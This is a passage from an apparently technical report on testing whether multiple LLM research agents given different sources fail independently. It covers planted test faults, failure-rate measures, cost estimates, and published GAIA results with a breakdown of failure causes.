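These are again Brier scores. Opus was the most accurate when it did its own research, and Gemini was the most accurate with the summaries. A test on Opus alone would have made the summaries look much worse than a test on Gemini alone. The comparison changed both the research procedure and the documents, and it measured accuracy, not whether models failed on the same questions.

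The test should also include faults that the developer plants, such as a false certificate date in one source, because natural faults may be too rare to study efficiently. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 7.7% to 5.7% requires about 2,500 tasks per group if the groups work on different tasks. Running every group on the same tasks usually reduces that number.

Planted faults make the difference much easier to see. In the certificate example, a false shared source makes the vote fail every time. If only one of three independent sources is false, the vote fails when either of the other agents errs, which happens on 1 − 0.855² = 26.9% of tasks. A few dozen tasks could reveal that gap. The developer still has to estimate how often such faults occur in ordinary use. The test must also include tasks without a planted fault, to see whether the extra sources lower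 normal accuracy. Planting some faults in a shared origin would test whether the sources are as separate as they seem.

The groups should run at about the same time or on stored pages. Selvam and Ghosh ran all the Brave questions, then all the Tavily questions, then all the Firecrawl questions, in a little over two hours. They acknowledge that this does not fully separate the effect of the provider from the effect of collection time.

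At 13 cents a run, 27 runs on each of 500 questions would cost about $1,750. According to FutureSearch, the newest models at maximum effort cost more than $3 per forecast, and running one through its benchmark once costs more than $6,000. Repeating that 27 times would cost more than $160,000, so most developers will have to start with a cheaper model or fewer combinations.

### What the measures can hide

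The main measures are the joint failure rate (how often two or more attempts are wrong), its ratio to the rate expected if the agents failed independently, the oracle union (how often at least one attempt is right), and the accuracy of the merged answer. The table applies them to the four cases above.

| Sources | Average agent errs | Joint failure | Ratio to independence | Oracle union | Accuracy after vote |
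|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | 14.5% | 7.7% | 1.34 | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| Three good and independent | 14.5% | 5.7% | 1.00 | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| Two added sources are weak | 18.7% | 9.1% | 1.00 | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| Mostly one origin | 14.5% | 7.2% | 1.26 | 95.9% | 92.8% |

The third row has a perfect ratio, a nearly perfect oracle union and the worst final accuracy. A developer who looked only at independence would choose that arrangement over the shared source and get more failures.

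The joint failure rate can fall because every agent became more accurate, even if the agents are no less likely to share their remaining errors. The ratio corrects for average accuracy, but it also rises when some tasks are harder than others, as may have happened in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment. Comparing the ratio for different sources with the ratio for repeated runs on the same questions removes much of this problem.

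Guessing can raise the oracle union. If three agents answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one is right 87.5% of the time, but nobody could tell which one to believe. Accuracy after merging matters most to the user, but it depends on the merging rule. A poor judge can hide a real gain from new sources, and a better judge introduced at the same time can raise accuracy even if the sources don't help.

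### Results with a rerun control

Xu and colleagues compared three attempts that had identical instructions with three that had deliberately different strategies. The strategies could differ in their preferred information sources, among other things, but the researchers did not assign each attempt a separate source. The table shows accuracy when a judge chose among the three attempts, with the oracle union in brackets.

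| GAIA level | Single-attempt system | Three identical instructions | Three different strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 43.2% | 56.7% (70.0%) | 51.9% (59.3%) |
| Middle | 25.8% | 23.1% (42.3%) | 38.7% (48.4%) |
| Hardest | 9.2% | 10.8% (11.5%) | 11.5% (16.2%) |

On the easiest tasks, the different strategies beat the single attempt by almost nine points, but repetition gained more. On the middle level, repetition did slightly worse than the single attempt even though its oracle union was much higher, which suggests that the judge often chose badly. The different strategies gained 13 points on that level. On the hardest tasks, neither approach made much difference, and the different strategies used 131,000 tokens per task compared with 84,000 for repetition, so the budgets were not equal.

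The samples also seem small. The percentages for three attempts at the two easier levels are consistent with about 30 scored runs each, so even a gap of 10 or 15 points could be partly luck.

Adding attempts did not reliably improve accuracy either. On the middle level, going from three varied attempts to five left accuracy at 33% when each attempt worked through its steps in order. Accuracy rose from 32% to 37% when some steps ran in parallel, and fell from 29% to 25% when the system split the work more aggressively. Token use rose by more than a fifth in every case.

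Jeong and colleagues' debates give stronger support for different inputs, because the pair with different tools beat both pairs that shared a tool. The Metaculus comparison and Selvam and Ghosh's comparison tested which search provider is best, so the near-ties they found do not rule out a gain from combining providers. The benchmark planned by He and Yu would meet most of the conditions for a fair test, but their paper reports no model results.

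### How many failures better inputs could repair

Before paying for new sources, a developer can read through past failures and count how many came from missing or wrong evidence. Xu and colleagues did this for 104 failed cases.

| Main cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning or calculation, despite relevant information | 64 | 62% |
| Failure to find, extract or verify evidence | 24 | 23% |
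| An early mistake that later steps carried forward | 11 | 11% |
| Parallel branches that duplicated each other | 5 | 5% |

Better inputs would have removed 23% of the failures if they had repaired every retrieval failure and nothing else, and 38% if they had also repaired every carried-forward mistake and every case of duplicated work. Both figures are optimistic because they include failures that better inputs would not have fixed. In some retrieval failures, the system could not extract evidence from a file it already had, and some early mistakes were errors of reasoning.

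Different tools or documents might prevent some of the 64 reasoning and calculation errors. A separately written calculator might prevent a numerical mistake, and a clearer document might prevent a misreading. But a second search provider would probably do little for an agent that already had the relevant information but used the wrong formula.

The analysis covers one system on one benchmark, mostly with the model Qwen-Plus, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere. It also counts final failures without showing how often all the parallel attempts failed for the same reason. Such a count can miss errors in the sources. If every agent and the person grading the answers trust the same outdated directory, the wrong answer isn't counted as a failure.
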